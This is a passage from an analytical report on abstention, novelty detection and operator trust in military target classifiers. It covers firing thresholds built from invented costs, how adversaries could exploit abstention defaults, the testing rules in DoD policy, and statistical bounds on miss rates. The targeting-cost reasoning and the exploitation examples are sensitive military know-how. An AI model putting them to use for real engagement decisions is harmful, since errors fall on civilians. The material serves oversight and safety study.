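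Abstaining on both novel inputs and likely errors also changes how to score a detector. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) explains that novelty detection separates novel inputs from familiar ones, while abstention separates correct answers from both wrong answers and novel inputs. If the classifier mislabels a familiar type of truck as a tank, flagging it counts as a false alarm in a novelty test but a success in an abstention test.

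The best system depends on how serious each kind of error is, which *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) leaves to the user to decide. Suppose system A lets through 30 mislabelled familiar vehicles and 10 unfamiliar ambulances, and system B lets through 10 and 20. If every error counts as 1, B is better, with a total of 30 against 40. If an error on an ambulance counts as 5, A is better, with 80 against 110. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that current measures still mostly score the detection of misclassified and unfamiliar objects separately.

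### Abstention when conditions change

Lehmann and colleagues tested abstention on their satellite images by having classifiers refuse the 10 percent with the lowest confidence. This fixed the answer rate at 90 percent in every condition, so the test does not show how many images a classifier with a fixed confidence threshold would have refused. The gain in accuracy from refusing shrank towards zero as the damage to the images increased, and under heavy sensor noise it was slightly negative for three satellite-pretrained encoders. At the mean accuracy of 0.15 under the heaviest cloud, a classifier that gained no accuracy from refusing would answer 900 of 1,000 images and get about 765 wrong.

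Part of this decline is arithmetic. When 850 of 1,000 labels are wrong, refusing 100 labels raises accuracy only from 15 to 16.7 percent, even with a perfect ranking. Lehmann and colleagues therefore also report the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (eAURC), which is how far the classifier's error rate exceeds that of a perfect ranking, averaged over all answer rates. As a baseline, refusing at random gives an eAURC of −a ln a for a classifier with accuracy a.

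| Condition | Accuracy | Measured eAURC | eAURC if refusals were random | Measured as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.147 | 26% |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

The last two columns are approximate because they use accuracy averaged over encoders and datasets. They suggest that confidence was still somewhat informative under heavy cloud, but much less so than on clear images.

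Raising the threshold in Chow's rule to 0.90 would not have caught the worst errors, in which the image's features were strongly altered and the classifier gave a wrong label with confidence above 0.9. Averaged over the three kinds of damage, these errors made up 9.9 percent of test images. The share was 14 percent for satellite-pretrained encoders and 6 percent for those pretrained on photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on the features instead of the softmax values, but they did not test this.

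Rabanser and Papernot found the same trend on distorted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital. As the distortion or other shift grew stronger, accuracy among answered inputs fell further below what a perfect ranking of the inputs would give. They recommend pairing abstention with a check for dataset shift.

The evidence from video is milder. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames of each video and then with only six.

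| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all valid answers | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Answer rate at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate among answered | 9.4% | 9.3% |

The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 when it received only a third of the frames, and Ortiz concludes that its confidence does not reflect when it is likely to be wrong. But the overall error rate rose by less than four points, so the missing frames mattered little for most questions and there was little reason for confidence to fall. At the fixed threshold, the model refused more questions and the error rate among those it answered hardly changed, which is what a user would want. However, it made only 18 errors on answered questions in one condition and 15 in the other, so the study could have missed a difference of several points.

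In theory, abstention can protect against any change in the inputs, but the classifier may refuse many of them. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee that holds under arbitrary shift needs either assumptions about the shift or permission to abstain. PQ learning, a framework from 2020, relies on abstention. The learner gets labelled examples from familiar conditions and unlabelled ones from the new conditions. The resulting classifier must make few errors on the new examples it answers and refuse few of the familiar ones. A classifier that refused every vehicle in fog could meet both requirements. The framework also assumes that the rule linking images to labels stays the same, so it gives no protection when the true label is missing from the classifier's list.

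### What the weapon does after a refusal

A weapon system must respond in some way when its classifier declines to answer. It can hold fire, hand the decision to a person or fall back on simpler rules. Under US policy, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended should end it or get more input from an operator.

The costs of the two possible mistakes help decide between firing and holding. If q is the probability that the object is a legitimate target, C<sub>w</sub> the cost of a wrong shot and C<sub>m</sub> the cost of not firing at a real target, firing is cheaper when

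$$q > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

The costs in the table are invented, and they compress lives and military losses into one scale that people would dispute.

| Situation | Wrong shot | Missed target | Fire only if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition attacking vehicles on a road that ambulances use | 50 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Munition hunting a launcher about to fire on a city | 50 | 25 | 0.67 |
| Ship defending itself from a missile, with only birds and decoys nearby | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |
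| The same ship near an airliner route | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |

After a refusal, the crew has to estimate q from other information, such as the object's speed or intelligence about the area. If q is 0.3, holding fire has an expected loss of 0.3 for the munition on the road, and firing has an expected loss of 35. For the ship among birds and decoys, the expected loss is 15 for holding and 0.7 for firing. The munition can therefore hold fire by default, but doing so is dangerous for the ship. Near the airliner route, the ship should hold fire, because the expected loss is 70 for firing and 15 for holding.

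The penalty for refusing also changes with time. A ship tracking an object 20 kilometres away can wait for a better look, but a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about 67 seconds. Each refusal uses up some of that time, and the ship may be lost if the classifier refuses for too long. Chow's rule handles this if the penalty for refusing rises as the object approaches, which lowers the threshold for answering. A loitering munition can often circle again, although its fuel limits how long it can wait.

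Handing a declined case to a person works only if someone has time to review it and a working link. If a classifier declines to classify 200 of 1,000 vehicles in an hour and each takes a person 30 seconds to review, that is 100 minutes of work, so two people are needed to keep up. Jamming can cut a munition's link entirely, so its designers have to choose another default before launch.

Simpler rules suit the ship better than the munition. A ship can treat any object that flies fast, low and straight towards it as a threat, which may catch a type of missile the classifier has never seen. A simple rule for a munition, such as "hot and the size of a vehicle", ignores the details that distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier. An army could instead use a simple rule that only restricts fire, such as a ban on attacks near a hospital.

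An enemy can exploit whichever default response to abstention the designers choose. If munitions hold fire whenever the classifier abstains, tank crews gain by adding odd shapes that make it abstain. If a ship with 40 interceptors fires one at every object it cannot identify, 40 cheap drones can use up its interceptors before the first missile arrives.

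## How operators respond to confidence figures and novelty warnings

When a system refers a doubtful object to an operator, the outcome depends on what the operator does next. A novelty warning helps if it arrives while the operator still has a choice, if warnings are rare enough that the operator keeps reading them, and if the operator would act differently without it. A detector can separate new objects from familiar ones well in a test and still meet none of these conditions.

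### A day with 107 warnings

Suppose a sensor records 1,000 objects in a day, and ten of them are of a new kind. The detector flags 80 percent of new objects and wrongly flags 10 percent of familiar ones. It therefore flags eight new objects and 99 familiar ones, so about one in 13 of its 107 flags is correct. Two of the 893 unflagged objects are new.

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 93 percent. Inkawhich measured 84 percent for held-out vehicles, and a detector at that level would catch only 55 percent of new objects at the same false alarm rate.

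If π is the share of objects that are new, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that a flagged object is new is

$$P(\text{new} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table keeps the detector fixed and changes only the number of new objects.

| New objects among 1,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are new objects | New objects without a flag | Share of unflagged objects that are new |
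|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 101 | 0.8% | 0.2 on average | 0.02% |
| 10 | 107 | 7.5% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 170 | 47% | 20 | 2.4% |
| 200 | 240 | 67% | 40 | 5.3% |

In every row, a flag multiplies the odds that the object is new by eight. The operator also needs the starting odds, which the detector can't supply. A fixed message such as "probably new" would be badly wrong in the first row but fair in the last.

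### When a flag changes the decision

If the ten new objects are converted ambulances and the other 990 are enemy vehicles that the crew may attack, 99 percent of all the objects are legitimate targets. That share is 92.5 percent among the objects the detector flags and 99.8 percent among the rest.

Under the invented costs from the last section, a munition on a road that ambulances use should fire only if the probability that the object is an enemy vehicle exceeds 98 percent. A flag therefore changes its decision. If it ignores all flags, it hits ten ambulances at a cost of 50 each, or 500. If it holds fire on every flagged object, it hits two ambulances, which cost 100, and spares 99 enemy vehicles at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 199.

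For the munition hunting a launcher, the probability needs to exceed only 67 percent, and missing a target counts as a loss of 25. Obeying the flags would give a total loss of 2 × 50 + 99 × 25 = 2,575, compared with 500 for ignoring them. A well-informed crew would ignore every flag, so the detector would be useless to it.

A second look at the object is often a better response than either firing or holding fire. If a second look always settles the matter, the crew fires on two ambulances, for a total loss of 100, and takes 107 second looks. This is better than ignoring the flags if each look adds a loss of less than 3.7 on the same scale, about one thirteenth of the loss from a wrong shot. That fraction equals the share of flags that are real, so checks with a higher loss are worthwhile when false alarms are rarer.

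### What repeated false alarms do

Checking 107 flags at 30 seconds each takes the operator about 54 minutes. If the flags come in random order, the chance that the first ten are all false is about 44 percent, and for the first 20 it is about 18 percent. An operator who has checked 20 ordinary trucks in a row has some reason to stop checking, even though the detector is performing as its makers promised. If the operator checks only half of the flags, the crew finds about four of the ten new objects, so the effective detection rate falls from 80 percent to 40 percent.

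Research on warning systems distinguishes compliance, which is acting as if something is wrong when the warning sounds, from reliance, which is acting as if all is well when it doesn't. In principle, compliance should depend on the share of warnings that are real, here 7.5 percent, and reliance on the share of unflagged objects that are familiar, here 99.8 percent. But in experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in 2007 and by Rice and McCarley in 2011, an aid's false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while its misses lowered only reliance.

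False alarms therefore do more harm than wasting operators' time. Designers can grade warnings as strong or weak instead of raising the threshold and missing more new objects. With the bell curves assumed above, a stricter threshold for strong warnings that wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar objects would catch about 42 percent of new ones. The 107 flags would then split into 14 strong warnings and 93 weak ones, with about four new objects in each group. An operator short of time could check only the strong warnings and still find about half of the flagged new objects.

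### Silence and the combat identification aid

Armies already have a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query to transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets. A reply identifies a friend, but the user must interpret the lack of a reply, which may mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken or missing.

The table assumes 100 contacts, all friends or enemies, and shows how much the meaning of "no answer" varies.

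| Enemies among 100 contacts | Friends' transponders that fail | Contacts that give no answer | Share of these that are friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 52.5 | 5% |
| 50 | 20% | 60 | 17% |
| 50 | 40% | 70 | 29% |
| 10 | 20% | 28 | 64% |

In the last row the transponders work as well as in the second, but most contacts that don't answer are friends because there are many more friends overall. The same base-rate effect made most of the novelty flags false.

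Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian defence research project that studied how people use such an aid. Because earlier studies had no clear definition of reliance, the project's researchers built a measure from signal detection theory. It starts from the share of enemies a participant shoots, H, and the share of friends, F. In the usual notation, where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve,

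$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \beta = \exp\!\left(\frac{z(F)^2 - z(H)^2}{2}\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{best}} = \frac{P(\text{friend})}{P(\text{enemy})} \times \frac{\text{cost of shooting a friend}}{\text{cost of sparing an enemy}}$$

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the participant tells friends from enemies. Response bias, β, measures how much evidence the participant requires before shooting, and a lower value means the participant shoots more readily. The researchers compared each participant's bias with the best possible bias.

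Suppose that, among contacts that give no answer, a participant shoots 95 percent of the enemies and 30 percent of the friends, which gives a bias of 0.30. If half of all contacts are enemies and both mistakes are equally bad, the best bias is 0.2 when a fifth of the transponders fail and 0.4 when two fifths do. The same behavior therefore relies too little on the missing answer in the first case and too much in the second. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as the other mistake, the best values become 2 and 4, and the participant is far too ready to shoot in either case.

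One of the project's experiments, reported by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands in *Human Factors*, tested whether people use the aid better when told how reliable it is. Participants who were not told had difficulty estimating its reliability. Their trust followed what they believed about the aid, and their use of it followed their trust, but belief and use were not highly correlated. Participants who knew the true reliability trusted and used the aid appropriately.

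This is encouraging for novelty warnings but hard to copy. An army can measure a transponder's failure rate by testing the equipment, but the share of novelty warnings that are correct depends on what is on the road that day. A figure from last month's trial may therefore mislead an operator as much as having no figure.

Another experiment in the project compared simulated aids with features of the real prototypes. How the user activated the aid and the form of its answer affected participants' trust, but generally not their reliance. Bryant warns that changes in trust could affect how people use the real system, so laboratory results for a display may not hold for the version soldiers carry.

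### People share some of the classifier's weaknesses

The argument for handing doubtful objects to a person depends on people being less easily fooled than the classifier. The Canadian experiments partly support this assumption but also show where it fails.

Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, asked participants to play an infantry soldier in a modified video game and shoot only enemies. Uniforms, equipment and the identification system distinguished the two sides. In some blocks of trials, a friend might have a feature that normally marks an enemy. When that feature was conspicuous, participants tended to shoot more friends. When the enemy's features were uncertain instead, they shot fewer enemies, and the number of friends they shot did not change.

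The converted ambulance has the hull of a personnel carrier, a conspicuous enemy feature that may mislead a person looking at a thermal image just as it misleads the classifier. Asking a person helps most when that person has other information, such as a radio report or a view from a different angle.

In another experiment from the project, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a virtual village in four blocks of 12 encounters. Before some blocks, they read that there was a general threat. In those blocks they reported hostile contacts more often and misidentified friends and neutrals as hostile slightly more often, an effect that Bryant calls marginal. A threat briefing may therefore change how an operator treats the same ambiguous warning.

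### Showing a confidence figure

An operator can use a confidence figure to decide whether to accept the classifier's label or use their own judgment. In the invented test from the calibration section, the classifier was right on 540 of the 600 vehicles it reported at 0.95 and on 260 of the 400 it reported at 0.70, or 800 of 1,000 in all. Suppose the operator alone is right on 80 percent of the vehicles in each group. If the operator accepts the labels at 0.95 and uses their own judgment on the rest, they get 540 + 320 = 860 right, 60 more than either the operator or the classifier alone.

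The same habit does harm with the converted ambulance. The classifier gives it a confidence of 0.93, which is in the range the operator has learned to accept. An operator who saw no confidence figures might have glanced at every vehicle.

How a confidence figure is displayed also affects how operators use it. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson showed the combat identification aid's reliability either as a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability dropped or as a proportion on a continuous scale. Some versions put this information in the symbol that gave the aid's answer, and others showed it separately. According to Bryant, participants told friends from enemies better with the fading graphic, and relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both its answer and its reliability. For a target display, this favours drawing a fainter box around a vehicle when confidence is low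 rather than printing a number in a corner of the screen.

Gardony and colleagues describe research from civilian uses in which frequencies such as "1 out of 10" conveyed uncertainty better than percentages, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. "About one flag in 13 is a new object" would therefore probably work better than "7.5 percent". They also describe hypothetical outcome plots, which are animations in which each frame shows a random draw from the possible outcomes. For the ambulance, about 93 frames in 100 would read "personnel carrier", five "tank", and the rest "launcher" or "truck". The animation accurately conveys the softmax values, so it also leaves out the possibility that the vehicle belongs to none of these four classes.

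### Trials with prediction sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial of conformal prediction sets with members of the public. They criticised earlier work for using simulated experts, testing only whether people should be free to answer outside the set, or showing participants hand-picked images, which breaks the coverage guarantee.

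Each participant did one of three civilian tasks: naming objects photographed from difficult viewpoints, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a person, place or thing named in a sentence. A third of the conditions gave no help, a third showed the model's three most likely labels, and a third showed a conformal set. Participants practised on 20 examples, saw the coverage guarantee beside the labels, and earned more for accurate answers. The researchers matched the error rates of the two kinds of list, so the main difference was that conformal sets got longer when the model was less certain.

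| Task | Possible labels | Top label correct | Top three contain the answer | Conformal set contains the answer | Average length of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 10 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, participants were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed labels. They were not always faster than participants with no help.

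*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two imaginary users who help explain the result. An expert verifier always finds the right label if the set contains it, so their accuracy equals the coverage. A random guesser picks any label from the set. On the object task, an expert verifier would be right 94.1 percent of the time with conformal sets and 95.0 percent with three labels. A random guesser would be right about 32 percent of the time with three labels and at least 56 percent with conformal sets, if coverage were the same for sets of every length. Shorter lists therefore give the most help to people who can't judge the image themselves. An experienced analyst would probably gain less than Cresswell and colleagues' participants did.

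The trial had no group that saw only the model's top label, which is what a target classifier normally shows. Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included such a group in a large online experiment. On easy images, people with prediction sets were no more accurate than people with one label or a fixed number of labels, and sometimes less. Sets gave some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were short. Participants could still find a correct label for these images, so they resemble a known target in unfamiliar conditions, such as a truck in fog, more than an object the classifier has no label for, such as an ambulance.

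None of this carries over easily to new types of object. Cresswell and colleagues' participants had to choose one of the listed labels, and the correct one was always available. They also saw the right answer after every choice, so they could learn how far to trust the sets, which a drone crew can seldom do. The screen would show the ambulance's set, which contains only "personnel carrier", beside a 95 percent guarantee. Cresswell and colleagues also describe a proposal to restrict experts to the labels in the set. This would do even more damage, because it would forbid an operator who recognised the ambulance from reporting it.

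### Coarse categories and the word "unknown"

When a classifier cannot decide between a tank and a personnel carrier, it can report "armoured vehicle" instead of a list. This label would also be true of the converted ambulance, but a crew could not determine from it whether they may attack.

*Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) compares such coarse labels with ordinary prediction sets. In a preliminary study, its authors judged 500 examples where the two methods gave different outputs. On two datasets, 52 and 58 percent of their judgments favoured the coarse labels. They preferred ordinary sets when these were short, and coarse labels when they were unsure or the categories were very fine. Very general labels such as "object" were mostly unhelpful. The judges had designed the method they preferred, and they agreed with each other only moderately, so the percentages are weak evidence.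 Their reasons are more useful. On a road, "vehicle" rules out almost nothing, and a label has to be specific enough to rule something out.

The word "unknown" creates a different problem, because people guess who or what the unknown target is. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024), a press release about a study in *PLOS ONE*, reports that about one in four Americans supported a military strike that would kill a civilian, but 53 percent supported it when the bystander was "unidentified". Support was lower in Britain. In both countries, people who considered civilians acceptable targets were more likely to assume that the unidentified bystander was an enemy fighter.

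These participants had no military role and answered a hypothetical question about a bystander, whereas a novelty detector labels the possible target. Soldiers also have training and rules for such cases. Even so, a designer who puts "unknown" on a screen to make an operator more careful may get the opposite effect. A label that includes the next step, such as "no match: check before engaging", leaves less for the operator to interpret, though it would need testing too.

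Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, argues that automatic identification should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the decision-maker. The transferable belief model lets a system assign belief to groups of possibilities as well as to single ones. For the half-hidden truck, the system could assign most of its belief to "truck, carrier or tank", and for an object with almost no evidence, to the whole list of possibilities. A display could then show "one of these three" or "too little evidence" instead of labelling both cases "unknown".

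The remaining option is to let the operator judge the evidence, for example by placing the new image beside the training images whose features lie closest. For the ambulance these would all be personnel carriers, and an operator might notice the red cross or the raised roof that the carriers lack. This works only where people can see the difference, so it suits video better than radar range profiles. Tarek Abdelzaher, a computer scientist who worked with the U.S. Army on its uncertainty research, made the related point that operators of old radar screens could see the dots themselves and knew what a dot meant.

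| Display | What the operator sees for the ambulance | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| A number | "Personnel carrier, 0.93" | Simulated combat tasks: knowing an aid's overall reliability improved its use |
| A coarse category | "Armoured vehicle" | Civilian tasks, judged by the method's own designers |
| "Unknown" | The word, if the detector catches it | Public survey: support for a strike rose |
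| A label set | "Personnel carrier" alone | Civilian trials: better than three fixed labels, no better than one label on easy images |
| Nearest examples | Pictures of personnel carriers | No test in any of these studies |

### Under time pressure

Most of the prediction-set evidence comes from people who had no time limit, and live-fire tests are closer to combat conditions. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements* describes a test in which 12 military police soldiers fired M16 rifles at friendly and enemy targets. They wore goggles that blocked different amounts of light, and their rifles had an identification aid that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected the soldiers' shooting, but not the number of enemy targets they missed. The aid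 added almost nothing to their reaction time, so a simple signal need not slow a soldier down. With only 12 soldiers, the test could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect on missed targets.

A signal that calls for a second look takes more time than one the operator can read at a glance. A missile that reaches a ship in 67 seconds, as in the last section, leaves time for perhaps two 30-second checks. If three flags come up at once, at least one goes unchecked. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern covers all approvals, but it is stronger for warning systems, which add work when the operator has the least time.

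Designers can remove some of this load by having the software act on the warning automatically, for instance by withholding the option to fire until someone has looked. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes a similar argument about prediction sets. It notes a persistent gap between progress in the methods and their practical impact, and suggests that this is because predictions are almost never the end goal. Users want to control how errors affect the decisions that follow.

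Armies are still working out how to measure whether operators respond well. In 2023, the US Department of Defense set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's actual reliability. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, report on the Army's part of this effort, developing standards for testing such trust in armament systems that use AI. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System Performance for Decision-Making* proposes simulated battles in which users of a military map application see target reports with and without the reports' uncertainty displayed.

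A test of novelty warnings would need to include some objects that belong to no listed class, which the combat identification and prediction-set experiments did not. These objects would have to appear at a realistic rate, perhaps ten in 1,000. At that rate, a participant who sees 100 objects meets about one new object, and 37 sessions in 100 contain none, so the experimenters would need many sessions to learn how people respond to the rare warning that is real. Raising the rate to one in five would require fewer sessions, but two thirds of the flags would then be real, and participants would have good reason to heed warnings that an operator in the field might have learned to ignore.

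## What the rules ask for, and what testing can show

The main US policy on weapons that can select their own targets is still Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the 2023 directive from the first section. No replacement had appeared by early December 2026. The Department of Defense (2025) lists the directive among the policies behind its guidebook on testing autonomous systems. In January 2026 the department, now also called the Department of War, adopted a new AI strategy, but the directive stayed in force. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the strategy as giving priority to speed, with new timelines for AI development.

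### What the directive requires

Weapons must be tested rigorously in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. The 2012 version of the rules used "ensure", and Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the new wording softer. It is also closer to what tests can show, because no number of successful trials rules out a failure in the next one.

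A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask its operator for more input. This rule protects against unfamiliar objects only if the system can detect that something is wrong. Suppose a munition within its time and area limits labels the converted ambulance "armoured personnel carrier, 0.93". Nothing in its data triggers a stop, so it completes the attack.

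The Department of Defense would still count that attack as a failure. Its definition of an unintended engagement covers force against objects that commanders did not mean to target, and its list of possible causes of failure includes decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing.

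Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the operating environment and the input data. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially from those approved. Retraining a classifier to recognise ambulances, or moving it from open desert to a city, could therefore require a new review.

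The exemptions from this review cover semi-autonomous weapons, and operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks by engaging equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The testing requirements still apply to the exempt weapons.

### What the test guidance adds

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests of systems that use AI. Testers must keep an independent dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. It must include "out-of-distribution samples" as well as familiar ones.

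According to the manual, these samples are meant to demonstrate robustness to changing conditions. A truck in fog suits that purpose, but the converted ambulance does not, and the manual has no separate test for new types of object. A test team could therefore follow the manual using only known vehicles in new weather.

Other parts of the manual would help an operator who meets something new. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict the system's behaviour outside its expected performance envelope. They must also support monitoring after fielding, such as automatic alerts or a return to a safer mode, and the timely detection of data drift. The manual excludes generative AI until test methods for it mature, so it does not yet cover vision-language models.

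For earlier tests during development, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that average performance often describes a learned system poorly. Testers traditionally try a planned set of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. This works for aircraft, apart from exceptions that engineers know, such as speeds near that of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a neural network's output will change abruptly, so the traditional method tends to overestimate how predictable the network is. The guidebook recommends also searching for failures, using the results of each test to plan the next.

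Such a search finds weaknesses but does not measure how common they are. If testers looking for mistakes fool a classifier in 12 of 50 attempts, that does not imply it will fail on 24 percent of vehicles in the field.

### No numerical standard

Neither the directive nor the manual sets a numerical limit on calibration error, on the share of new objects a detector may miss, or on its false alarms. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains none. The manual lists accuracy, precision (here, the share of objects labelled "tank" that are tanks) and recall (the share of tanks that the classifier labels "tank"), but leaves the required values to each programme. Individual programmes may have numerical requirements in documents that are not public.

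No single probability threshold suits all weapons. With the invented figures in the abstention section, a munition on a road that ambulances use should fire only above a probability of 0.98, while a ship with only birds and decoys nearby should fire above 0.02. The directive likewise ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement.

Without a numerical threshold, a programme in a hurry can call almost any result sufficient. A rule could require each programme to state, before its tests begin, the largest miss rate it will accept, for which types of object, at what false alarm rate and with what statistical confidence.

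### Who checks

Much of the department's wider AI policy depends on its small Responsible AI Division. GAO found that the division had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The directive requires autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI plan, but 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. A council where the military services could discuss shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommends that the department define how often the council meets and address the division's staffing needs.

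KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, as a careful team would. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The tenets come from a memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said a memo is different from a department instruction.

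Ten projects cannot represent the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring still matter for novelty detection, because types of object that first appear after the trials can be detected only while a system is in use.

Recent orders also aim to speed up approval. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons in September 2026, and *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued it in November. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use case unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must also reuse test results that another service has cleared when commanders face the same threat.

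Reusing test results saves time when a second test would only repeat the first. For a learned classifier, though, a new location can be a material change even if the hardware and software stay the same. A detector that passed its tests at a desert base has not been tested on the gulls and fishing drones at a port. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a separate memo that sets up a new way of buying autonomous systems, with an emphasis on rapid testing and fielding.

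### What 300 trials without a miss establish

Suppose testers show a detector 300 objects of types missing from the classifier's list, and it flags all of them. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

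With no misses in 300 trials, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 percent, the same as the bound for the 299 error-free answers in the abstention section. One miss would raise it to 1.6 percent, and ten would raise it to 5.6 percent. Showing a miss rate below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 trials without a miss.

The formula counts independent trials, and photographs of the same vehicle are not independent. Suppose the 300 images show five vehicles of each of six types, with ten images per vehicle. How much the test establishes depends on what the army wants to predict.

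| Question | Independent trials | Upper bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Will it miss another image of these vehicles? | 300 images | 1% |
| Will it miss another vehicle of these types? | 30 vehicles | 9.5% |
| Will it miss another type? | 6 types | 39% |

An operator worried about unfamiliar objects needs the last row. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would require testing 59 types without a miss, and the standard MSTAR set has only ten. Even the 39 percent bound assumes that the testers drew the six types at random from everything the weapon might encounter. If they used whatever vehicles were on the range, the result gives no bound for other types.

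A detector can also pass by flagging everything. Testers therefore need to fix the threshold beforehand and report how many familiar vehicles the detector flags at that threshold. Once the developers see the results and adjust the detector, the same 300 images can no longer give an independent result.

Testing calibration also takes large samples. If a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.93 to each of 100 vehicles and is right on 93 of them, its true accuracy at that confidence could plausibly be from about 88 to 98 percent. With 1,000 vehicles, the range narrows to about 91 to 95 percent.

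### Putting a detector into an assurance case

Engineers can use such results in an assurance case, also called a safety case. Hodge and colleagues, in their 2025 University of York survey, describe it as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers identify how the whole system could cause harm, then work out what each component must do to prevent it. Independent testers verify the learned component before deployment. Someone has to approve the case, and engineers must maintain it while the system operates.

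In a safety case, novelty detection can serve as an acceptance criterion during development and as a monitor in use, warning when the system leaves the conditions for which its designers claim safety. The designers also need an update strategy that explains how to respond immediately to a warning, assess its impact and correct the problem. The detector can also fail, so the safety case needs evidence about it too.

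For a munition, the argument could start from a simple product:

$$\text{wrong strikes per object} = \pi \times m \times a$$

π is the share of objects that are protected and of an unlisted type, m is the detector's miss rate on them, and a is the chance that the munition attacks one that the detector missed. If one object in 100 is a converted ambulance, the detector misses 10 percent of them, and the munition attacks every one the detector misses, then the munition wrongly strikes one object in 1,000. If the army can accept only one in 10,000, the engineers have to cut one of the three factors to a tenth of its value.

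| Evidence for the detector | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Object types chosen by an independent team and withheld from the developers | Tuning to the types that developers expect | Types that nobody on the team thought of |
| Fresh recordings with other vehicles, places and seasons | Test images that closely resemble the training images | Conditions that change later |
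| A threshold fixed before the test | Picking the threshold that gives the best result | Whether the false alarm rate holds in the field |
| Monitoring in use | Field conditions that drift away from the trial | Missed objects that nobody checks |

The independent team matters because developers will tend to choose unknown types they already have in mind. A useful team for a vehicle classifier might include a military doctor and someone who knows local farm machinery.

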